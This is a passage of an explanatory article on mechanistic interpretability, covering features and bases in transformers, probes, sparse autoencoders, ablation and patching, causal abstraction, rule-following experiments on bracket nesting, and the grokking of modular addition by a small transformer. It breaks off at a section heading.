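# Whether transformers learn the unstated rules of a task, and in which directions they represent them

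## What do transformers learn from, and what is a feature or a basis inside them?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large transformers, and researchers train tiny ones on sums or records of board games because small networks are easier to analyze. Developers almost always train transformers on examples without stating the rules behind them. For instance, they supply text without an explanation of its grammar, game records without the rules of the game, or answers to sums without the method. Researchers want to know whether a transformer trained this way learns the missing rule, something close to it, or only many local patterns. They also want to know how the numbers inside the network represent the quantities that such a rule would need. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability,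 the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks.

### Training on the next token

Software splits the training text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols. Given a sequence of tokens, the transformer outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training text might contain sums done on a twelve-hour clock, such as 9 + 5 = 2, 7 + 8 = 3 and 4 + 6 = 10, without stating the rule, which is to subtract 12 from any total above 12.

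After "9 + 5 =" the network assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability on the token that followed. Equal probability on all twelve answers gives a loss of ln 12, or about 2.5. A probability of 0.9 on "2" gives a loss of about 0.1. The program then shifts each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

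The loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs. There are just 144 sums of this kind, so a network that had memorised all 144 answers would have the same training loss as one that adds and wraps round.

### Inside one layer

At every token position the network keeps a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. It begins as a learned vector for the token at that position, and each layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

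h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Layers only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus every contribution so far, and a researcher can examine each contribution separately.

Attn stands for attention, the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the second position's value the head copies into the stream at the first, after multiplying it by a fourth matrix. In the clock sum, the network has to produce its answer at the "=" sign, and only attention can bring it information about the 5 and the 9, which are one and three positions back.

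The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position alone:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a larger number of hidden units. The function σ acts on each unit separately. In the original transformer, σ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The hidden units, measured after σ, are called neurons. W₂ maps their values back to the width of the stream. After the last layer adds to the stream, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token, called a logit, and the scores become probabilities.

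### Features, directions and bases

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the first number being 9 or the text being in Korean. Stricter definitions have problems. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but this would include odd mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, which would exclude anything a protein-folding network may have discovered that chemists have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still found no satisfying formal definition. Barez and colleagues add a condition that is important in practice, which is that changing the feature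 should change the model's behaviour.

Most work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁ times one fixed vector plus x₂ times another. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The assumption is only about how a feature is stored, and the feature may still be a complicated function of the input. Counterexamples are known, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings.

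Describing features as directions leaves open which directions they are. Suppose a network has two dimensions and stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). An input with the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 1 gives the vector (3, 1), whose coordinates are the two strengths. If we rotate both features by 45 degrees, the first lies along (0.71, 0.71), the second lies along (−0.71, 0.71), and the same input gives (1.41, 2.83). Neither coordinate now equals the strength of a feature, but we can still recover both strengths. Multiplying (1.41, 2.83) entry by entry with (0.71, 0.71) and adding the results gives 3, and doing the same with (−0.71, 0.71) gives 1.

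A basis is a set of directions in terms of which every vector can be written. The numbers a computer stores for a vector are its coordinates in the standard basis. Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something about the network makes its directions special and so encourages features to line up with them. The architecture can have this effect, and training might too. The neurons of the MLP have a privileged basis because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. In the example, the ReLU leaves the vector (0, 1) unchanged, but after the rotation it changes (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), so the rotated network computes something different. The residual stream contains no such operation, so one could rotate it without changing what the network computes, as long as one also rotated the weights around it. Even with a privileged basis, features often don't line up with neurons, as Elhage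 and colleagues point out.

A task basis is a different thing, a set of directions in which the computation for one particular task becomes simple. Clock sums have an obvious one. Put each number at its angle on the dial, 30 degrees per hour, and store the cosine and sine of that angle. Then 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees, the total is 420 degrees, and 420 degrees is the same place on the dial as 60, which is 2 o'clock. The wrapping-round takes care of itself. In cosines and sines the addition needs only a few products:

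cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

With a = 270° and b = 150°, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on this sort of arithmetic. Its solution used such wave-like (Fourier) components, and the researchers understood it only in retrospect. The cosine and sine directions need not line up with any coordinates of the stream, so someone who inspected the coordinates one at a time could miss even a very tidy computation.

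In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap a little, so the features are not fully separate as they are after a rotation. For example, a network can store three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is on, at strength 1, reading along each of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. When the second and third are both on at strength 1, the reading along each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well if features are sparse, meaning that few are on at once. Elhage and colleagues have trained small networks that adopt it, but superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

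The usual sign of superposition is a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would produce neurons like this, but they are weak evidence for it. In the 45-degree example, each coordinate also responds to two features, even though there are enough dimensions for all the features.

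### Finding variables and testing whether the model uses them

Researchers usually use a linear probe to find the direction for a property they have already chosen. They run the model on many inputs, save the activations at some layer, label each with the property (for example, whether the first number was even), and fit a linear classifier to predict the label. The classifier's weights give the direction. High accuracy on new inputs shows that a linear classifier can recover the property from the activations. To check that the probe hasn't just memorised its data, Hewitt and Liang proposed fitting the same probe to random labels and confirming that it does much worse.

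A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, serves when nobody has named the properties in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, the d's are a large dictionary of directions and the f's are strengths, none of them negative. Training penalises errors in the reconstruction and also the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and studied in detail a dictionary of 4,096 directions. A person, or another model, then looks at the inputs on which a direction is active and guesses what it stands for. The method yields candidates. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can return substantially different dictionaries, so a direction's appearance in one of them doesn't establish it as a unit of the model's own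 computation.

Neither tool shows that the model uses the information the tool finds. Later layers may ignore information that an earlier layer left in the stream. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on a model's final layer could recover the right answer even on trials where the model had just answered wrongly. The probe's accuracy on those trials was 0.739, about 37 times chance.

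Finding out whether a model uses a piece of information requires intervening on the model. Ablation removes part of the model's internal activity and checks whether its behaviour suffers. The crude form sets a component's output to zero, and a milder one sets it to its average over a dataset. Ablation can also remove a single direction. For the earlier vector (1.41, 2.83), subtracting its component along (0.71, 0.71), which is (2.12, 2.12), leaves (−0.71, 0.71). This removes the first feature and leaves the second at its strength of 1. Elazar and colleagues removed directions that probes had found, a method they named amnesic probing, and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's performance depended on the information.

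Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to decompose a published probe for true and false statements. They ranked the SAE's directions by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Ablating directions that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating directions that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent. The study is a small preprint on one model, and the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent on held-out statements. Still, much of what the probe relied on seems to have had little effect on the model's answers.

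Ablation can also understate a head's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. In one measurement they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching is more selective than deletion, because it swaps in an activation from another input. For example, a researcher can run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as the output of one MLP, replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. What the experiment can detect depends on the pair of inputs. If the saved run had used the Italian for "The Colosseum is in", the same swap would have tested for information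 about the language instead. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs it, and a component can pass one test and fail the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results can also depend on how success is measured and how the input is corrupted, so a single patching result deserves some caution.

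Many such experiments together can identify a circuit, the subset of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. A standard example is the circuit that completes repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a small transformer uses two attention heads to predict C. An early head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a later head uses that information to find the position of C and copies C as the prediction. The transformer learns to continue the sequence as before, although the training data never states that rule. Researchers test a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with activations from corrupted inputs and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour.

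Suppose someone claims that a transformer trained on game records has learned the rules and "computes the board, then the legal moves". If so, the model represents the contents of each square and uses them in later steps. To check this, a researcher must find the direction that represents a square being occupied, change the activation along it, and see whether the predicted moves become those that are legal on the altered board. The researcher has to guess how the model represents a square, and the guess can be wrong. Bricken and colleagues recall that Li and colleagues found features that did not seem to be directions, until Nanda and colleagues reinterpreted the features and found that they were. A failed search for a variable is therefore evidence against the rule only to the extent that the researcher had reason to think the search covered the right directions.

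## What counts as a rule that a model has learned?

A claim that a transformer has learned a rule can rest on four kinds of test, each asking for more than the one before.

1. The model's outputs agree with the rule on familiar inputs, meaning new examples of the kind it trained on. A model that passes has done more than memorise its training examples, but any other rule that gives the same answers on those inputs would pass as well.
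2. The outputs agree with the rule on inputs where rival rules give different answers. Passing eliminates the rivals that the researcher thought to include.
3. The network contains variables that match the rule's intermediate steps, and changing one of them changes the output as the rule predicts. Passing is evidence that the rule describes how the network gets its answers as well as what the answers are.
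4. The model can state the rule. Passing shows that the model has the rule in a form it can put into words.

Stating the rule is the most demanding test only if the model has already passed the other tests. A language model can repeat a grammar rule from a textbook in its training data and break it in the next sentence.

### Fitting a rule and following it

Long before transformers existed, philosophers had worked out why agreement with a rule is weak evidence that the rule has been learned. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly, as a falling stone fits the law of gravity. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps produce that behaviour. Quine was thinking of grammars, where two different sets of rules can generate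 exactly the same English sentences. Every speaker's behaviour then fits both sets, and the sentences a speaker accepts cannot show which set guides her, if either does.

Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Linguists wanted to say that unstated rules can also guide speakers, and Quine asked what evidence could support that. Such evidence is hard to get from people, but researchers can change a variable inside a network and observe the effect on its output. They can therefore look for evidence that a rule guides the model even if the model never states it.

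Saul Kripke made the problem harder in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with an invented operation called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus, because quus gives the same answers as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. Now you are asked for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if you meant plus all along, and 5 if you meant quus. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125 correct. Your past answers don't settle it. The sceptic argues that your tendency to answer 125 doesn't either, because people also tend to make mistakes, and a tendency only shows what you will answer, not what you should.

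We can test a network directly on 68 + 57. But any set of tests is finite, so there is always another rule that matches addition on every number tested and differs only on larger ones. And if the network outputs 5, we still have to decide whether it made a mistake in addition or followed quus correctly.

### Two rules for brackets

Rival rules in real experiments are less contrived. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of round brackets true or false. A string's running depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The string has equal numbers of each if the depth ends at zero. It is properly nested if the depth also never falls below zero, so that every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. Every training string either met both conditions and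 was labeled true, or met neither and was labeled false. A model could therefore label them all correctly by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting.

| String | Running depth | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Opening bracket first | Where strings like it appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | training |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | no | no | yes | training |
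| `))(` | −1, −2, −1 | no | no | no | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | yes | no | yes | test only |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | yes | no | no | test only |

The string `())(` separates the two rules. It has two brackets of each kind, but its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

The researchers trained 270 models, 90 each with one, two and three layers. They also varied the number of attention heads, the random starting weights, the order of the examples and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Each model was trained on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, five times each. There are about a trillion possible strings of 40 brackets, so memorizing the training strings would have helped little with new ones. Yet every model was at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings of the same kind as those in training.

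The models then labelled 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of brackets but were not nested. A model that counts brackets should label all of these true, while one that checks nesting should label them all false. Sixty-six models labelled every string true, and 61 of those had a single layer. Twenty-eight models, all with two or three layers, labelled at least 90 per cent of the strings false, though only three reached 100 per cent.

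Another 12 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, labelled about 55 per cent of the test strings false. Their answers were nearly identical, string by string, which random guessing would not produce. They answered true if a string began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one, as about 55 per cent of the test strings did. On familiar strings the same models did not use this shortcut, which would have mislabelled half of the false examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early in training, because many one-layer models seem to use it for a time.

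They also take the clusters as support for the view that rule-following is all or nothing, but their own figures are less clear-cut. More than half of the 270 models fall outside the three groups above, some only narrowly, and just 53 per cent settled into labelling at least 80 per cent of the test strings the same way. Chance also had a large influence. The share of strings labelled false could vary by more than 90 percentage points between models that differed only in their starting weights, or only in the order of their examples. Accuracy on familiar strings did not predict any of this.

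### Looking for the nesting rule inside the models

Each model produces its label at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined how much attention each head gave from that marker to each bracket. Some heads separated the positions with negative depth from the others. On `())(`, such a head would give the third bracket either the most attention or the least. No one-layer model had such a head. Among the two- and three-layer models, those that had one on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings.

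To test whether the heads were responsible, the researchers replaced the attention in every head with uniform attention, so that each position drew equally on everything before it. Some models had heads that consistently attended more to positions with negative depth on the test strings, and these models got worse at nesting, as expected. In other models, the heads attended more to negative positions if the string's final depth was negative, and more to the other positions if it wasn't. These models tended to get better at nesting, so an attention pattern that correlated with the nesting rule had apparently been interfering with it.

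Uniform attention is enough to check nesting. If each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, a first-layer head that averages these scores up to each position gets the running depth divided by the number of brackets so far. This average is negative exactly when the depth is negative. The MLP can then flag each position where the average is negative. A second-layer head can average the flags, and the result is above zero only if the depth went negative somewhere. One layer isn't enough for this method, because its attention runs before the MLP produces the flags.

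There are two reasons to be careful with the finding. The main experiment flattened all the heads at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to a particular head, although flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same direction. The improvement also depends on sorting the heads by their behavior on the test strings. When the researchers sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy on the test strings for both kinds of head.

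Heads don't always behave the same way on new inputs. Of those whose preference depended on the final depth in familiar strings, a quarter consistently detected negative depth in the test strings. A short description of a head can therefore be right about every input that a researcher checked and wrong about new ones. Ablation results on familiar strings can also be a poor guide to new ones. Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 per cent on average, but it had substantial effects on the test strings. Across models, the two effects correlated only weakly, at 0.24.

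Li and colleagues conclude that a model's internal structure can help predict its behaviour even where it doesn't cause that behaviour. Their results support this for small models on bracket tasks. But Quine's question was about causes, and finding a head that correlates with nesting without causing it doesn't show that the nesting rule guides the model.

### Causal abstraction

The most developed account of what it takes for a network to carry out a rule is causal abstraction. A researcher writes the rule as a small program with named variables, then proposes an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network's state and specifies how to read the variable's value from that part. The network implements the program if changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the program:

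τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, i is a change to it, H is the program, ω(i) is the matching change to the program, and τ translates states of the network into states of the program. The equation has to hold for every change in an agreed set. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that satisfying the equation doesn't by itself determine where in the network each variable is. The alignment therefore has to specify that separately.

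Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task from psychology. There are two pairs of items, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The program has one variable for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second pair matches, and it finishes by comparing the two. In a network that they built by hand, two hidden units deal with the first pair:

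h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both units are zero if the two items are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The alignment therefore counts the first pair as matching when h₁ = h₂.

Suppose the input is 3, 3, 5, 7. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. On a second input, 2, 6, 4, 4, the units are h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 4. We then copy those two values into the first run. In the program, this corresponds to switching "the first pair matches" to false, so neither pair matches and the answer becomes yes. If the alignment is right, the network's answer should also change to yes. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a definite prediction for each swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the program's answer.

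In trained networks, variables rarely match sets of neurons this neatly. When Geiger and other collaborators trained a network on the same task, they could match the variables only after rotating the activations of a layer. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the swaps produce the outputs that the program predicts.

### Can any program fit any network?

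A search for the alignment that best fits the program may succeed because the search is powerful. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the alignment, any program for a task fits any network, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart
- for each output, every layer has some state that leads to it
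- the network has room for the program's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the alignment can carry out the program's computation itself if it is a sufficiently complicated function and every input leaves a different state in the layer. It can work out the input from the state, calculate whatever variable the program needs, and, after a swap, return a state that leads to the predicted output.

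Geiger and colleagues give a small example of how relabelling can produce a variable that a circuit never computes. Their circuit works out whether the first pair matches, and separately works out the final answer from all four items at once. It never checks the second pair on its own. But the final answer is yes exactly when both pairs match or neither does, so the second pair matches exactly when "the first pair matches" and the final answer have the same value. One can therefore define the missing variable from the other two and describe the circuit as running the original program.

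Flexible alignments can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested models on sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The program's variable recorded the order in which the names occurred. With a flexible nonlinear alignment, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect even on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A linear alignment came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model.

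Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They reply that implementation may be easy to achieve, but a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do on untried inputs. If a child solves the pairs task by comparing two comparisons, she should be able to do it with arrows as soon as she can tell up from down. An alignment contrived to fit one set of inputs gives us no reason to expect this.

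An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the reply. A learned alignment had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in the alignment's own training data. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed this problem because they contained the same names as the training data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable alignment exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned one will work on new inputs. Alignments therefore need to be tested on new kinds of input, as the bracket models did.

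One could also allow only linear alignments, because later layers can easily use information stored in that form. This excludes many spurious fits, but not all. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but they still learned a linear alignment for Pythia-1B under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. The model's activations contain one direction that differs with gender and another that influences the verb. The alignment connected these directions, although the model itself does not.

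The same thing happened with the carried 1 in addition, a variable that a researcher might easily have believed in. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the team found a two-dimensional subspace that let them switch off the carry, so that 27 + 64 gave 81 instead of 91. But deleting the subspace only lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Backup components might hide some of the subspace's importance, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on it. The experiments used alignments slightly more flexible than rotations, which worked less well. The paper also proves that rotations can produce the same error under stricter conditions. A successful swap is therefore only partial evidence for a variable, and the evidence is much stronger if deleting the variable also damages the behaviour.

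### Is there anything inside to find?

All of this assumes that a network might contain more than statistics about which words occur together. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue against what they call the deflationary view, that a language model is just an enormous n-gram model, a program that counts how often each word follows each short sequence of words. After "The best pet is a", such a program predicts "dog" if "dog" followed those words more often than "cat" did. The view is simple, and it fits the fact that language models train on predicting the next token. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the training task reveals little about how a model performs it, and that researchers have found structures inside models that word-counting would not lead us to expect.

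They distinguish three grades of understanding, each building on the one below:

- Conceptual understanding consists in having a feature that connects the many ways in which one thing can appear. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a direction that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in reply to a question about food at McDonald's.
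- State-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts that could have been otherwise, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a circuit that produces them all.

Only principled understanding amounts to having learned a rule. A network could have a feature for each number on the clock and a stored answer for each of the 144 sums, but no circuit for adding. So the bridge feature is good evidence that models do more than count words, but it doesn't settle whether they combine concepts by rules or by many partial patterns. Cognitive scientists had already disputed this question about networks that formed English past tenses. Beckmann and Queloz regard the parallel mechanisms inside a model as a sign of how much its understanding differs from ours.

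### Describing an approximate rule

Models rarely follow a rule exactly. Only three of the 270 bracket models labelled every test string as the nesting rule requires, but some of the others followed the rule approximately. A useful claim about an approximate rule includes the rule itself, the inputs on which the model follows it, the error rate and the mechanism. For one of the better two-layer models, the claim might be that it follows the nesting rule on strings of up to 40 brackets, mislabels 10 per cent of the strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't correctly nested, and works by flagging positions with negative depth. Testing whether the model works by flagging these positions would require separate intervention experiments.

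A model's error rate is informative only if we know which inputs it was measured on. Judged by the nesting rule, a model that only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets has zero error on strings like those in Li and colleagues' training data, because the two rules agree on all of those strings. On their test strings, its error is 100 per cent. On random strings of 20 brackets, it is about 16 per cent, since 184,756 of the 1,048,576 possible strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and only 16,796 of those are properly nested.

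We can also always remove the error by complicating the rule. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that a simple program describes perfectly, with one exception. A second program that includes the exception would describe the network exactly. They suggest that the simple program might still be the better explanation, because it may predict the network's behaviour better elsewhere, and because the larger system may treat the exception as an error and tend to correct it.

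The mechanism can also help decide which rule a network has learned. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it answers 5 to 68 + 57. If the components that handle other sums also process this one, and an unrelated component interferes with the result, it makes sense to say that the network adds and has made a mistake. If the network has a component that detects numbers of 57 or more and switches the output to 5, it is better described as computing quus.

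## Can a small transformer find an exact rule from examples alone?

At least one small transformer has learned the exact rule for modular addition from examples alone. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The rule is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is above 112. They worked out from the weights how the network computed the answer, and tested their explanation by deleting parts of the computation.

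### Grokking

In 2022 Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on small algorithmic tasks. They noticed that a network could get every training example right, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right too, which they called grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some researchers suspected grokking happened only in transformers, until others saw it in other kinds of deep network.

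There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 6 comes after 5. The network had a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it went through the training sums 40,000 times with strong weight decay. It soon answered all the training sums correctly, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low until around the 10,000th pass and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

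By the end of training, the average loss on the test sums was 0.00000024, too low for the network to have got any of them wrong. A wrong answer means the network gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that sum is at least 0.69. One such error among some 8,900 test sums would have made the average more than 300 times as large. The network therefore computes the rule exactly on every input it can receive. Kripke's worry about sums too large to have been tested doesn't arise, because the network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number.

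### Adding with waves

The network uses the cosines and sines of several clock dials at once. On each dial, the angle between consecutive numbers is w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. When k = 1, the numbers go round the dial once, in order. When k = 2, each step is twice as long, so they go round twice, and so on.

1. The embedding, which turns each symbol into a vector, gives a the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and gives b the pair cos(wb), sin(wb).
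2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the total:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights give every candidate answer c a score:

   cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

This takes no further multiplication of activations, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store.
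4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of P, so the right answer always scores highest.

Take modulus 7, with a = 5 and b = 4. The total is 9, so the answer is 2. At k = 1 each number is worth 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 at 206 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The products give −0.22 for the cosine of the total and 0.97 for its sine. Those are the cosine and sine of 103 degrees, where 2 sits on the dial. The scores are:

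| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick out 2, where the wave's value is 1, compared with 0.62 at the neighbouring numbers. Adding waves of three frequencies widens the gap, because they all peak at 2 and largely cancel elsewhere. Their sum is 3 at 2 and −0.5 at every other number.

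At modulus 113, a single frequency would be nearly useless in practice, because the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### Checking that the waves carry the answer

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that nearly everything in the network was periodic. The embedding used mainly six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. The matrix that maps the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the neurons' activity was approximately a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), which explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

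To test whether the network used its periodic activity or merely produced it as a by-product, the researchers also ran ablations. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. In the neurons, keeping only the activity along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing only that activity raised the loss to 5.27, above the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

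This meets the standard of the previous section better than most claims about learned rules. The variables are present, the output depends on them, and deleting them destroys the behaviour, whereas deleting the spurious carry in Llama's addition did not. The parts are only approximate, since a wave of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in only 433 of the 512 neurons. The answers are still exact because the right answer only has to score higher than the rest.

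Nanda and colleagues used the same ablations to explain the sudden jump, deleting either the five frequencies or everything else from copies of the network saved during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the wave method for the training sums, although test accuracy barely moved. From then until about 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, and only then did test accuracy rise sharply. Weight decay appears to drive the change, since the wave method needs smaller weights than a table of answers. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks never grokked, and with enough training data the delay disappeared.

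Later work treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Barez and colleagues credit Varma and colleagues with using this account to predict two effects before anyone had looked for them. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, the late improvement stops partway. Barez and colleagues also report that grokking occurs outside algorithmic tasks and that the size of the initial weights can produce or prevent it.

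### Why these directions are not coordinates

Adding b to a number a is simple in terms of waves, but looks complicated if each number is a separate symbol, because it sends all 113 symbols to new ones. In the wave description, adding b rotates the pair (cos(wa), sin(wa)) by the angle wb at each frequency w, and no frequency affects another. The waves are a task basis because the structure of addition singles them out.

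As with the twelve-hour dial, the waves don't have to line up with single coordinates of the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues found them by applying a Fourier transform across the 113 numbers to separate the mixture of waves into its frequencies.

The task doesn't fix a single direction for each variable either. If we moved the zero point of a dial by 20 degrees, the new cosine and sine would be mixtures of the old ones, and the addition would still work after a matching change to the weights. Addition therefore determines a plane for each frequency but not the axes within it.

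The neurons align more closely with the task basis than the coordinates of the residual stream do, as expected, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Most neurons each respond to a single frequency, and 44 of them respond to frequency 14. No single neuron has to represent cos(w(a+b)), because the output weights recover it as a weighted sum over the whole group.

### Clock and pizza

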